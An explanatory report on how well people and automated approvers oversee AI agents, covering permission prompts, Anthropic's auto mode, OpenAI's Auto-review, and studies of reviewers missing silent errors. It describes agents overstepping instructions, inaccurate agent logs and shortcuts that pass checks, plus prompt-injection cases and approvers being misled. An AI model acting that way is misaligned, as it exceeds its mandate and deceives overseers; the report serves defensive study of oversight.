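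A more serious problem is that the testers may not have behaved like people at work. The code wasn't theirs, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. A developer guarding her own company's database would probably look harder. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and the dangerous command was more obvious than an agent's real mistakes tend to be. So the rate at work could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

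Two independent studies examined similar questions outside programming, though neither repeated Anthropic's design. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions in email, cloud documents and procurement. Each person made twelve decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can't identify the problem from the request alone.

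The researchers compared four ways of showing the request:

| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
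| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With the ordinary short prompt, volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The volunteers had a great advantage, because they had only twelve requests to review and half were unsafe, but they still approved more than half of the unsafe ones. The better displays helped a good deal, mostly by adding information, so part of the problem with permission prompts is that they leave out what the reviewer needs to know. The final improvement, from the log to the stated consequence, could be due to chance.

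Approvals take longer when the prompt shows more information. A clerk who releases 200 payments a day would spend about 54 minutes on the short prompts and 1 hour 51 minutes on the fullest display that states the consequence. That may be worth the extra time for 200 payments, but hardly for a thousand small steps.

The other study is more favourable to human approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of everyday tasks. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action, another left the decisions to a model, and a third wrote standing rules in advance. Yan's figures imply that the first group let through about 40% of the overreaching actions, the model about 46%, and the standing rules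 about 60%.

The gap between people and the model is under six points, and Yan's other comparisons are uncertain by 11 or 12 points either way, so there may be no real difference. Even so, the gap is much smaller than the automated approver's 75-point lead in Anthropic's experiment. This is probably partly because Yan's participants faced only 18 requests, more than a third of them improper, about things anyone can understand, such as spending money and deleting files. These are good conditions for human approval. A company could try to reproduce them by asking for approval rarely and about actions its staff understand, but it can't easily reproduce the high proportion of improper requests.

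### How the automated approver decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes the design, in which a separate model approves or blocks the agent's proposed actions. This approver receives the actions and the user's messages. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the approver to make a bad decision, and removes the files and web pages the agent has read because they might contain hostile instructions. A fast first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower pass reasons through the case.

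The fast pass alone blocked 8.5% of safe actions. Adding the slower pass cut this false alarm rate to 0.4%, measured on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff. But the share of dangerous actions that the approver missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic had only 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, so the true miss rate with both passes could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. A user who writes "clean up" has not agreed to a permanent deletion. In an office, a similar mistake would be letting an agent replace a supplier's bank details because the user had told it to "sort out this supplier's account".

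The 89% is hard to interpret because Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the August experiment, and an approver that blocked every request would have scored 100%. The 0.4% is reassuring, but it comes from an earlier version and from the staff of the company that built it.

Tests by outsiders have had worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the agent tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions. More than a third of the actions that changed anything never reached the approver, because they were edits to files within the project, which auto mode allows without checking. Of the actions it did check, the approver missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues chose difficult tasks and do not regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's.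 But it does suggest that the approver is much weaker when instructions are vague, as office instructions often are.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to office work, with simulated tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and general office software. It tested whether auto mode would allow actions that the task did not need, and gave more weight to actions that could do more harm. An unwanted payment to a stranger, for example, counted 27 times as much as an unneeded look at the account balance. By this weighted measure, auto mode allowed 30% of the unneeded actions, while four other automated safeguards allowed between 8% and 13%.

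Those four were stricter, but they also refused between 5% and 40% of a common set of 316 legitimate actions, while auto mode refused at most 2.5%. Sharma and colleagues therefore describe a lenient approver that rarely blocks legitimate actions, as one would expect of a product meant to replace tiresome prompts. Many of the actions it allowed were unnecessary but not dangerous, so the 30% is not the same kind of miss rate as Anthropic's 11%.

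They also noticed that auto mode allowed every action they tried when the user had told the agent to take it. This follows from the design, which is meant to stop an agent from exceeding its instructions. Auto mode would therefore give little protection if a clerk believed a forged email from her boss and passed the order on to the agent.

### Willison's objection

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, responded the day after Anthropic's announcement. He accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But the approver would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, or 116 of them.

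He worries less about accidents than about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. An 11% gap is more serious there because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. Resilient Cyber reports an earlier critique in which Willison objected that protection by an AI model is not deterministic. The model may allow an action it previously blocked, unlike a fixed rule such as one that blocks all payments to new accounts.

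Anthropic answers this worry with a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempted injections succeeded against Anthropic's three latest models in auto mode. The result is impressive, but it is weak evidence about the approver, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same models when permission checks were bypassed. Sharma and colleagues tested the approver separately from the agent's own caution and found that it would have allowed the actions needed for 74 of 581 planted attacks. An approver matters most when the agent has already been fooled, so this figure is more relevant to its value as a second line of defence.

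Willison wants more independent confirmation. He also describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop, in which the agent follows a software package's instructions to run a second package that steals data. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This is the most dependable option and suits tasks such as research on public sources, but not an agent whose job is to pay suppliers.

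### Ten dangerous actions among ten thousand

To compare the rates on the same workload, suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous and 9,990 are safe.

| Who decides | Where the rate comes from | Dangerous actions stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, on average | Anthropic's experiment, 13.6% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| A person, after 50 or more prompts | The same experiment, 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
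| The approver, obvious dangers | The same experiment, 89% | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| The approver, real cases of overstepping | Anthropic's 52 cases, 83% | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| The approver, vague instructions | Ji and colleagues, 19% | 1.9 | 8.1 |

At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, the approver stops more than six times as many dangerous actions as the person. With vague instructions, it does only slightly better than the person did, but nobody knows how well people would have done on those tasks, and they might have done worse than 13.6%.

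With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the approver also blocks about 40 safe actions, so fewer than one in five of its blocks stops a dangerous one. These false alarms are tolerable if the agent finds another way to do the job. Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts, which would come to 300 refusals. At most ten of those could concern dangerous actions, though the users may have had other good reasons for the rest.

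Approving 10,000 actions at ten seconds each takes almost 28 hours of labour. If the experiment is a fair guide, the company stops one or two dangerous actions in that time.

### What takes the person's place

An automated approver is only one part of the arrangement that replaces the prompts. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's March account and its August update, an action goes through these stages:

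1. Fixed rules allow actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, along with edits inside the project and anything the user has specifically permitted. Auto mode ignores permissions so broad that they would let nearly any command through.
2. The approver judges the rest. The deployer can tell it which systems belong to the company and which kinds of action to block.
3. Certain actions are forbidden outright, such as sending secrets outside the company. The approver is designed never to allow them, even if the user asks. To go ahead, the user must leave auto mode or do it herself.
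4. When the approver blocks something, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decisions return to the person. If nobody is there to ask, the run ends.

The rules in the first stage are predictable and take little computing to apply, but they need to be narrow. Sharma and colleagues calculated that a simple list of permitted tools would have allowed 36% of the needless actions in their test by weight, slightly more than auto mode did. A list that also fixed the exact recipients, files and amounts would have allowed 0.2%, but would also have blocked some actions that the tasks required. A rule that lets the invoice agent "make payments" therefore gives very little protection unless it also fixes the suppliers, bank accounts and amounts.

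It also matters who writes the rules. Yan's participants could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most decisions therefore came back to them during the day, and they approved them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Yan concludes that people are willing to express a preference but reluctant to commit to it. An employer would do better to set the important prohibitions itself than to leave them to each employee.

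The unchecked edits in the first stage are riskier outside programming. Anthropic allows them because developers keep earlier versions of their files and can review or reverse a change. Many offices keep suppliers' bank details in a shared spreadsheet that nobody reviews, so edits to that file need the same approval as payments.

The design removes people because they catch so little, but in the last stage it calls on them again, when the agent has repeatedly tried to do something dangerous. Conditions for human judgment are much better at this point because the requests are few, a good share of them may really be dangerous, and the repeated blocks are themselves a warning. The person still needs to know what the approver objected to, so showing her the same short prompts that she used to click through would waste this advantage.

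Hossain and colleagues built a safeguard that makes this division more explicit. Their software tracks where the contents of each file came from, checks every outgoing action against the user's original restrictions, and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. When it blocked every action not classified as allowed, the number of attacks that ended in an unsafe action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. The researchers suggest sending the unknown cases to a person, with a statement of what evidence is missing. The approach is attractive for office work, where restrictions such as "totals only" are common, but it depends on complete records of what the agent did. When the researchers removed some of the records, performance on harmless tasks dropped sharply.

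### From programming tools to office apps

Anthropic first offered auto mode to teams as a research preview, and in March 2026 described it as a replacement for running with no checks. It said auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. On 14 August auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. On 22 October Anthropic announced that from the following week it would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and that administrators of large organisations would be notified before it reached them. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Unattended runs and a configuration for American health data still start with manual approval.

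The October announcement extends the approver well beyond programmers, but Anthropic notes that the data in its August article concern only Claude Code. A coding agent's dangerous commands are often recognisable from their wording, whereas an email promising a customer a refund reads the same whether or not the company owes one. The 89% figure therefore may not apply to such cases.

OpenAI introduced a comparable design, Auto-review, in its coding agent Codex in April 2026. It relies more on confinement. The agent works in a sandbox with limited access to files and no network connection, and the approver examines only requests to reach outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The approver allowed 713 of the remaining 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer route for 4 of those 7, so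 only 3 reached a person. Without the approver, a person would have had to answer all 720.

OpenAI's approver refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions, close to Anthropic's 89%, though the tests were different. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving commands and that it would not reliably detect a model hiding its intentions. They do not expect approvers of this kind ever to provide firm guarantees.

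Confinement should carry over well to much office work. An agent that drafts reports can work on copies in a private folder, without being able to send anything, and needs no permission until it has something to deliver. Confinement helps less with a payment agent, whose job is to act outside the folder. But the bank or the accounting system can enforce narrow limits that stop many bad payments without anyone's attention, leaving the clerk more time for unusual payments.

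## Checking the agent's account of its work and the finished result

Limits on what an agent may do leave the supervisor with fewer actions to approve, but she still receives finished work, such as a report, a set of accounts or a shortlist of applicants. A competent person who looks at the work will see an empty file or a column that doesn't add up, but is much less likely to see silent errors, which set off no alarm and pass the routine checks. Companies usually assume that such a person will see whatever is wrong.

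### Why people accept an answer they have already seen

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A clerk commits an error of commission if she pays a duplicate invoice because the agent marked it as valid. She commits an error of omission if she misses the duplicate because she reads only the agent's list of doubtful invoices.

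People leave an AI system's mistakes uncorrected partly because fixing them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey traced over-reliance in aviation, medicine and the military to the way people divide their limited attention. It is often sensible to pay less attention to something a reliable machine already handles, which makes the habit hard to break.

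Anchoring can mislead even a supervisor who doesn't trust the agent, because people's estimates shift towards a number they have already seen. Suppose a clerk has to estimate how much her company owes for work that suppliers haven't billed yet. From the contracts alone, she would correctly estimate £60,000. After seeing the agent's figure of £40,000, she checks the contracts, decides that figure is too low and writes down £45,000. Her correction leaves three quarters of the error in place.

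*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often wrong advice changes an expert's mind. Medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. Bad advice therefore overturned a correct judgment in about 7% of all assessments. The rate was higher among assessments where the advice was bad, since the 560 also include cases where it was good. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

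There is also evidence that people who are competent at a task resist automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their own work, while several of the other nine studies hired online workers to judge things they knew little about. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the West Point military academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks less often than members of the public did.

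These results are encouraging for a company that has its own accountants review an agent's accounts. But most of this research concerns advice, where the person looks at a case and the machine adds a recommendation. An agent delivers finished work, and the supervisor may never have looked at the case. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence on oversight predates agents that work for long periods, and that researchers have rarely tested whether that evidence applies to such agents.

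### What an agent's account leaves out

A supervisor who did not watch the work can check the trace, but traces are often too long to read. In an example from Passi and Singh, a system of five agents had to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log was 7,230 words long. Most supervisors will instead read a summary, often one the agent wrote.

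The agent's account of its work may be wrong. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant used the web-browsing agent Magentic-UI to order a pizza and side dishes. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, but the basket held only two. Asking the agent to explain its steps doesn't solve this problem. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or false in ways that are hard to detect, so they consider them a poor substitute for proper records.

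An accurate account can also mislead. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes an agent that searched an archive for records from a particular year. The search tool reported finding 20 documents but left out 4,752 others that also matched. The agent reviewed the 20 and carried on. Anyone who checked its answer against the tool's reply would have found it accurate. Similarly, an invoice agent could report that it had paid every March invoice when it had seen only the first page of the list. To discover this, the supervisor needs the number of March invoices from the accounting system itself.

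Agents also report that they have checked their work, and they usually have. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on technical tasks and found that they checked a finished solution more than 99% of the time. When a check indicated an error, it was right about 93% of the time. But many wrong solutions passed the checks, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they correctly detected. A supervisor should therefore take an agent's warning seriously but give little weight to its report that the work is fine.

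The supervisor also can't rely on cross-examining the agent. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged a model's answers by talking to the model. The study found no evidence that they were more accurate than the model alone, although some led it into contradictions that exposed a wrong answer. The model was a version of GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Questioning a newer model might expose its mistakes more easily, or it might produce more convincing arguments for them.

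### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies to find out how people check an agent's work and whether a better display would help. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, participants gave Magentic-UI three set tasks and could intervene whenever they liked. The person and the agent together failed in ten of twelve attempts at the aquarium question, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and one of nine attempts to order a pizza.

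The aquarium errors were small and easy to miss. For six participants, the agent guessed the child's price. Only three of them noticed, and none of the three worked out the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, which she thought defeated the purpose, but decided to trust it anyway.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and asked 12 people to judge finished answers. Eight of the participants had also been in the first study.

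| Summary | What it shows | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's steps in order | 39% | 92% |
| Citation | The answer with a short justification, linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | What the answer had to satisfy, and what the agent assumed | 65% | 100% |

The comparison is rough because each summary had its own three tasks, and the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. The participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or that they would have done the same.

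A human colleague's description of a sensible method is decent evidence of what they did, because somebody who can describe one has usually followed it and would probably mention having guessed one of the prices. An agent's summary may contain the line "looked up ticket prices" whether the agent found the child's price or made one up, so the line can't help the reader tell which happened. The flowchart consisted almost entirely of such lines, which may be why people did worst with it. Yet participants also felt lost when a summary gave too little of the process, and they went back to the full trace most often when they had the specification.

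The third study tested a display that combined the best features of earlier displays. It listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary display for four answers and the new one for four.

People who recognised an error did so faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, although the new one was intended to reveal errors. Overall accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain came entirely from right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the old display.

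Participants who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one. With so few participants, the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large, but there is a plausible explanation. The display put a green tick next to each requirement the agent claimed in its trace to have met, even when the claim was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. Such a checklist looks like an inspection of the work but only repeats the agent's claims.

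Participants also tended to check what was easy to check. They confirmed the arithmetic, or that a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. An accountant reviewing an agent's expense report may likewise check that the figures add up but miss that the agent copied them from the wrong receipts.

### A correct number reached by a shortcut

Checking only the result can miss problems too, even though a plausible process can be so misleading, as Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows. Scientists there were testing how well agents could do ordinary laboratory analysis. In one task, an agent had to use data from videos of fruit flies to compare how fast the flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies.

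The agent produced a tidy file with figures inside the permitted margin of error, and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at about the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

This matters even when the number is right, because nobody would know it was right without the reference answer, which exists only in a test. The next time, the agent might pick an unusual fly. An agent that estimated a company's travel costs by multiplying one employee's expenses by the number of staff might come within 2% of the true figure in March and be off by half in April, but its two reports would look equally professional.

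In another of the laboratory's tasks, agents had to label each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so if an agent moves data between them carelessly, every label shifts by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible, but the labels describe the wrong moments. The office equivalent would be a spreadsheet in which the total is correct but every payment is one row too low, beside the wrong supplier.

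The lead researcher had a quick way to catch some mistakes. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted both and checked whether one line rose as the other fell. If they didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes seconds and doesn't depend on the agent's explanation, but it requires someone who knows how flies walk. It also wouldn't reveal that every label was one frame late, because the lines would still alternate.

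The biologists' experience is compatible with the Microsoft findings. An outline of the process misled the Microsoft participants, whereas the biologists examined how the agent had carried out a particular step. A reviewer with ten minutes would probably do better to examine one or two steps where an error would change the result than to read a summary of every step.

### How checking goes wrong

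*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tracked reviewers closely to see where they went wrong. The researchers, at the National University of Singapore and the MIT Media Lab, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent delivered one correct solution, one with an error that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a silent error that passed them. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

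Participants fixed the silent error in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). The table covers all 71 tasks.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something that mattered for this task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 |
| Understood that it was an error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

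Two more errors were fixed in other ways, bringing the total to 28. Almost everyone did some checking. The largest loss came when people checked the wrong things, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for.

In one task, which was close to bookkeeping, the agent had to write code to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example might not reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the error at once, because the balance should have been zero, but thinking of that test takes skill.

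The improvement in the second round fits this explanation. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out. They did extra checking about as often as before, in just over 90% of tasks, but more of their checks addressed the actual requirements and they understood the results better. The study had no group without feedback, so practice may also have helped.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the silent error. Of their 43 confidence ratings on tasks where the error remained, 34 (79%) were 4 or 5 out of 5, and ratings were about as high on tasks where they had fixed it. Seeing their first results did not make their ratings noticeably more cautious. Time was a better guide, as participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 on those where they did not, though the repair itself took some of the extra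 time. A manager will therefore learn more by asking what someone tested than by asking whether they are sure.

Skill in the programming language helped people fix the silent errors. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the trend is what one would expect. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An accountant who has never used an agent may therefore be better at reviewing its accounts than an experienced agent user who knows little accounting.

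Participants seemed more alert for a short time after a visible failure. When a silent error came in the task right after a visible one, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues regard the finding as suggestive. Overall, participants caught about 40% of silent errors whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round. If the effect is real, a supervisor who becomes more careful after a visible failure may become less careful again once the agent does a task correctly.

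The detection rates depend heavily on which errors the researchers planted. Participants fixed 75% of the billing errors but only 8% of the errors in another task, so neither 28% nor 51% is a general estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. The tasks were also short and the stakes low, and some participants said they would have checked more if the work had mattered.

### Silent errors in finance, law and recruitment

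*MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested agents that build financial models in spreadsheets. On harder tasks the workbooks were still complete and well structured, but the calculations were more often wrong, and even the most accurate agent got only 59% right. One agent entered a payroll-tax payment as money coming in. Another included 45 quarterly loan payments when there should have been 46. These errors are easy to understand once someone points them out, but a reviewer can't detect them from the spreadsheet's appearance.

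In 28% of the attempts with wrong calculations, the error arose because the agent lacked professional judgment and ignored a standard practice that an expert would follow without being told. If the instructions don't mention the practice, a reviewer who compares the workbook with them will find that it complies, so only someone who knows the profession is likely to object.

Lawyers have a similar difficulty with citations. Invented cases have embarrassed lawyers in court, but they are fairly easy to expose because they aren't in the database. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found subtler mistakes harder to spot. One described legal research tools that cite a real case for a principle the case does not support. A reviewer has to read the judgment to discover that kind of error.

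Software can do some of this checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked AI models to find them. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of the errors. But its overall score, which also counts false alarms, was only 55.0%, implying that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. All the models had trouble with the subtle errors. A lawyer could use such a tool to decide what to read first, but would be unwise to skip all the passages it didn't flag.

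*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test on ordinary office work. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed jobs such as screening CVs, sorting news articles and adding customer reviews to a spreadsheet. Every job contained a mistake. In the CV task, the agent had accepted a candidate's fictional home town as a place in Europe. Participants who had the agent's chat, a list of completed steps and the output recognised that the job had gone wrong in 7 of 23 sessions (30%). When they could also open a diagram of the workflow, they recognised it in 15 of 23 (65%).

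This seems to contradict the Microsoft result, in which people did worst with a flowchart. The results probably differ because the diagrams contained different information. The Microsoft flowchart summarised the steps and linked some of them to screenshots. Wu and colleagues' tool let reviewers click on any step to see its input and output data, so they could notice, for instance, that the agent had added all the reviews instead of only the new ones. Participants succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence.

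However, every job in the test had gone wrong, so a participant who distrusted everything would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore can't show how often the diagram would lead people to reject good work.

Review was an imperfect safeguard long before agents arrived, so it is also unfair to compare these reviewers with a perfect one. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that scientists who review other people's papers miss most of the errors that experimenters insert, agree only weakly with one another and improve little with training. But agents have increased the amount of polished work that one person can be asked to judge.

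### Techniques that make errors easier to find

Before the run, the supervisor can write down what the result must satisfy, while she is thinking about the job and not about the agent's answer. For a payment run, she might require that every bank account match the one in the supplier's contract. The agent should then list the assumptions it made, such as that the tax on hotel bills is recoverable. Participants in the Microsoft research liked such lists, and two found errors by reading them. They also valued being told what the agent had looked for but not found.

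The list needs at least three possible answers for each requirement: met, not met and not established. If the agent fills in the list, the list may make people more confident without making them more accurate. The accounting system can compare the bank accounts instead, and a person can confirm the requirements that need judgment.

*Sources should appear beside the claims they support.* Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Showing the relevant clause next to the sentence that depends on it is therefore much more useful than linking to a sixty-page contract. Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on any part of a result to see the steps behind it. The effort saved in checking can determine whether an agent is worth having. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026)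 found agents considerably faster than auditors at audit tasks, but notes that their value also depends on how easily auditors can review their work.

Sources shown beside claims cover only what the agent used, so they don't help a reviewer find what it left out. A participant in the Microsoft research complained that citations forced reviewers to follow the agent's own path when there were many other sources on the web. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) therefore aims to show lawyers what a summary omits as well as which of its claims the testimony doesn't support. Without such a tool, a reviewer can pick a few important facts from the source documents and check whether they appear in the report.

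A reviewer can record her own judgment before seeing the agent's answer. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and according to *Trusting the Tool* it reduces over-reliance. It gives her something to compare with the agent's answer and keeps that answer from anchoring her first estimate. She may still abandon her estimate afterwards. The medical experts had all made their own assessments first, yet they dropped some correct ones after receiving bad advice.

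People can also benefit from an AI model's analysis after giving their own answer. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered questions, read a model's analysis and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, although some changed a right answer to a wrong one. Participants always answered before reading the analysis, so the experiment can't show how much that order contributed to the gain.

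A supervisor often needs only a rough expectation of the result before reading the agent's version. Writing the whole report first would defeat the purpose of having the agent. For example, before opening a payment run, a clerk might note that it should come to between £180,000 and £220,000 and include about 200 invoices. If the agent's total is £310,000, she has a reason to look further that did not come from the agent.

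A second check, such as an independent recalculation, helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 entries are wrong, the reviewer catches 50, and a second check would catch 60 on its own. If the two miss errors independently of each other, 50 × 0.4 = 20 wrong entries get past both. If the second check misses only errors that the reviewer also misses, 40 get past. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that tests no longer count as independent evidence when the same AI wrote both the code and the tests. An agent that misread a refund rule, for example, would probably repeat the mistake in its test.

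For mistakes that a company can define exactly, fixed rules are the better second check. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) gave two AI models 24 sets of technical evidence, each with one of four kinds of planted defect, such as outdated data. Both models accepted all 24. A simple rule-based program rejected all 24 and accepted six other sets that had no defects. The researchers had written its rules for these four kinds of defect, so the result doesn't show that rules can find unexpected mistakes. But a company knows many of its likely mistakes in advance and can write rules for them, such as a program that compares every invoice number with last year's payments.

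For the rest, the reviewer can redo a small part of the work from the original documents. The biologists could have calculated the averages for two flies by hand, and would have seen that the agent had no averages to compare with theirs. An accountant can take five payments from the bank statement and trace each to its invoice. This won't find a rare error, but it's a good way to discover whether the agent has used a wrong method throughout.

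### When the user's idea of a good result changes

All of these techniques use review to find errors, and better models should leave fewer to find. Defenders of human review can point out that it also lets people revise what they want. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that people's idea of a correct result changed as they worked. Some added dishes to their order after seeing the menu, and others wanted a different format after seeing the one they had asked for. One participant received five of the six recipes that matched her request, saw that one was missing and decided that five was enough.

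The aquarium task had no single right answer either. Of the three participants who noticed that prices changed daily, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices. A better agent could have found all the prices, but it could not have looked up which comparison the family cared about. It could have asked, and models may take over some of this work as they get better at asking useful questions. But people sometimes don't know what they want until they have seen a result.

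In two of the jobs in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the mistake was in the instructions, which the agent had carried out as written. In one, the prompt mixed up which news articles should go to the team's Slack channel and which to a spreadsheet. A more capable agent might have questioned this, but it would have had to guess the purpose, which the person already knew.

This is a good argument for keeping people involved, but it doesn't support the assumption that they will notice silent errors. Someone can be the only person who knows what she wants from a report and still miss a wrong figure in it. The argument also suggests a different review screen. Participants asked to be able to change an assumption and have the agent redo the work that depended on it, which is more useful to a person who has changed her mind than having to accept or reject the whole result.

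## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

After spotting a mistake, a supervisor still has to stop the agent. The makers of agents promise that users can step in at any time, but this works only if the supervisor notices the mistake while there is still something to prevent and the agent stops when told to. Otherwise, she needs a way to undo what the agent did.

### Four ways an intervention can fail

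Suppose the invoice agent enters the wrong bank account for a supplier. The supervisor can fail to prevent the loss in four ways:

- *No checkpoint before the action.* The agent pays as soon as it has matched the invoice, so nobody has a chance to object.
- *Notice that comes too late.* She sees the wrong account number at four o'clock, but the payment left at ten.
- *A stop that does not take effect.* She tells the agent to stop, and it goes on to the next payment.
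- *A result that nobody can reverse.* The agent halts, but the money has reached a stranger who won't return it.

These failures need different remedies. A faster stop button doesn't reverse a payment the agent sent six hours ago, and restoring the accounts from a backup doesn't recover money that a stranger has withdrawn.

### Failures on the public record

Wang and colleagues classified what went wrong between agents and people in 695 incidents, including the Kiro outage at Amazon. They searched 3,754 records from two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, for 98 agent products, the tag "agentic" and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each against the linked press reports and dropped 255, about half of them because the system was not really an agent.

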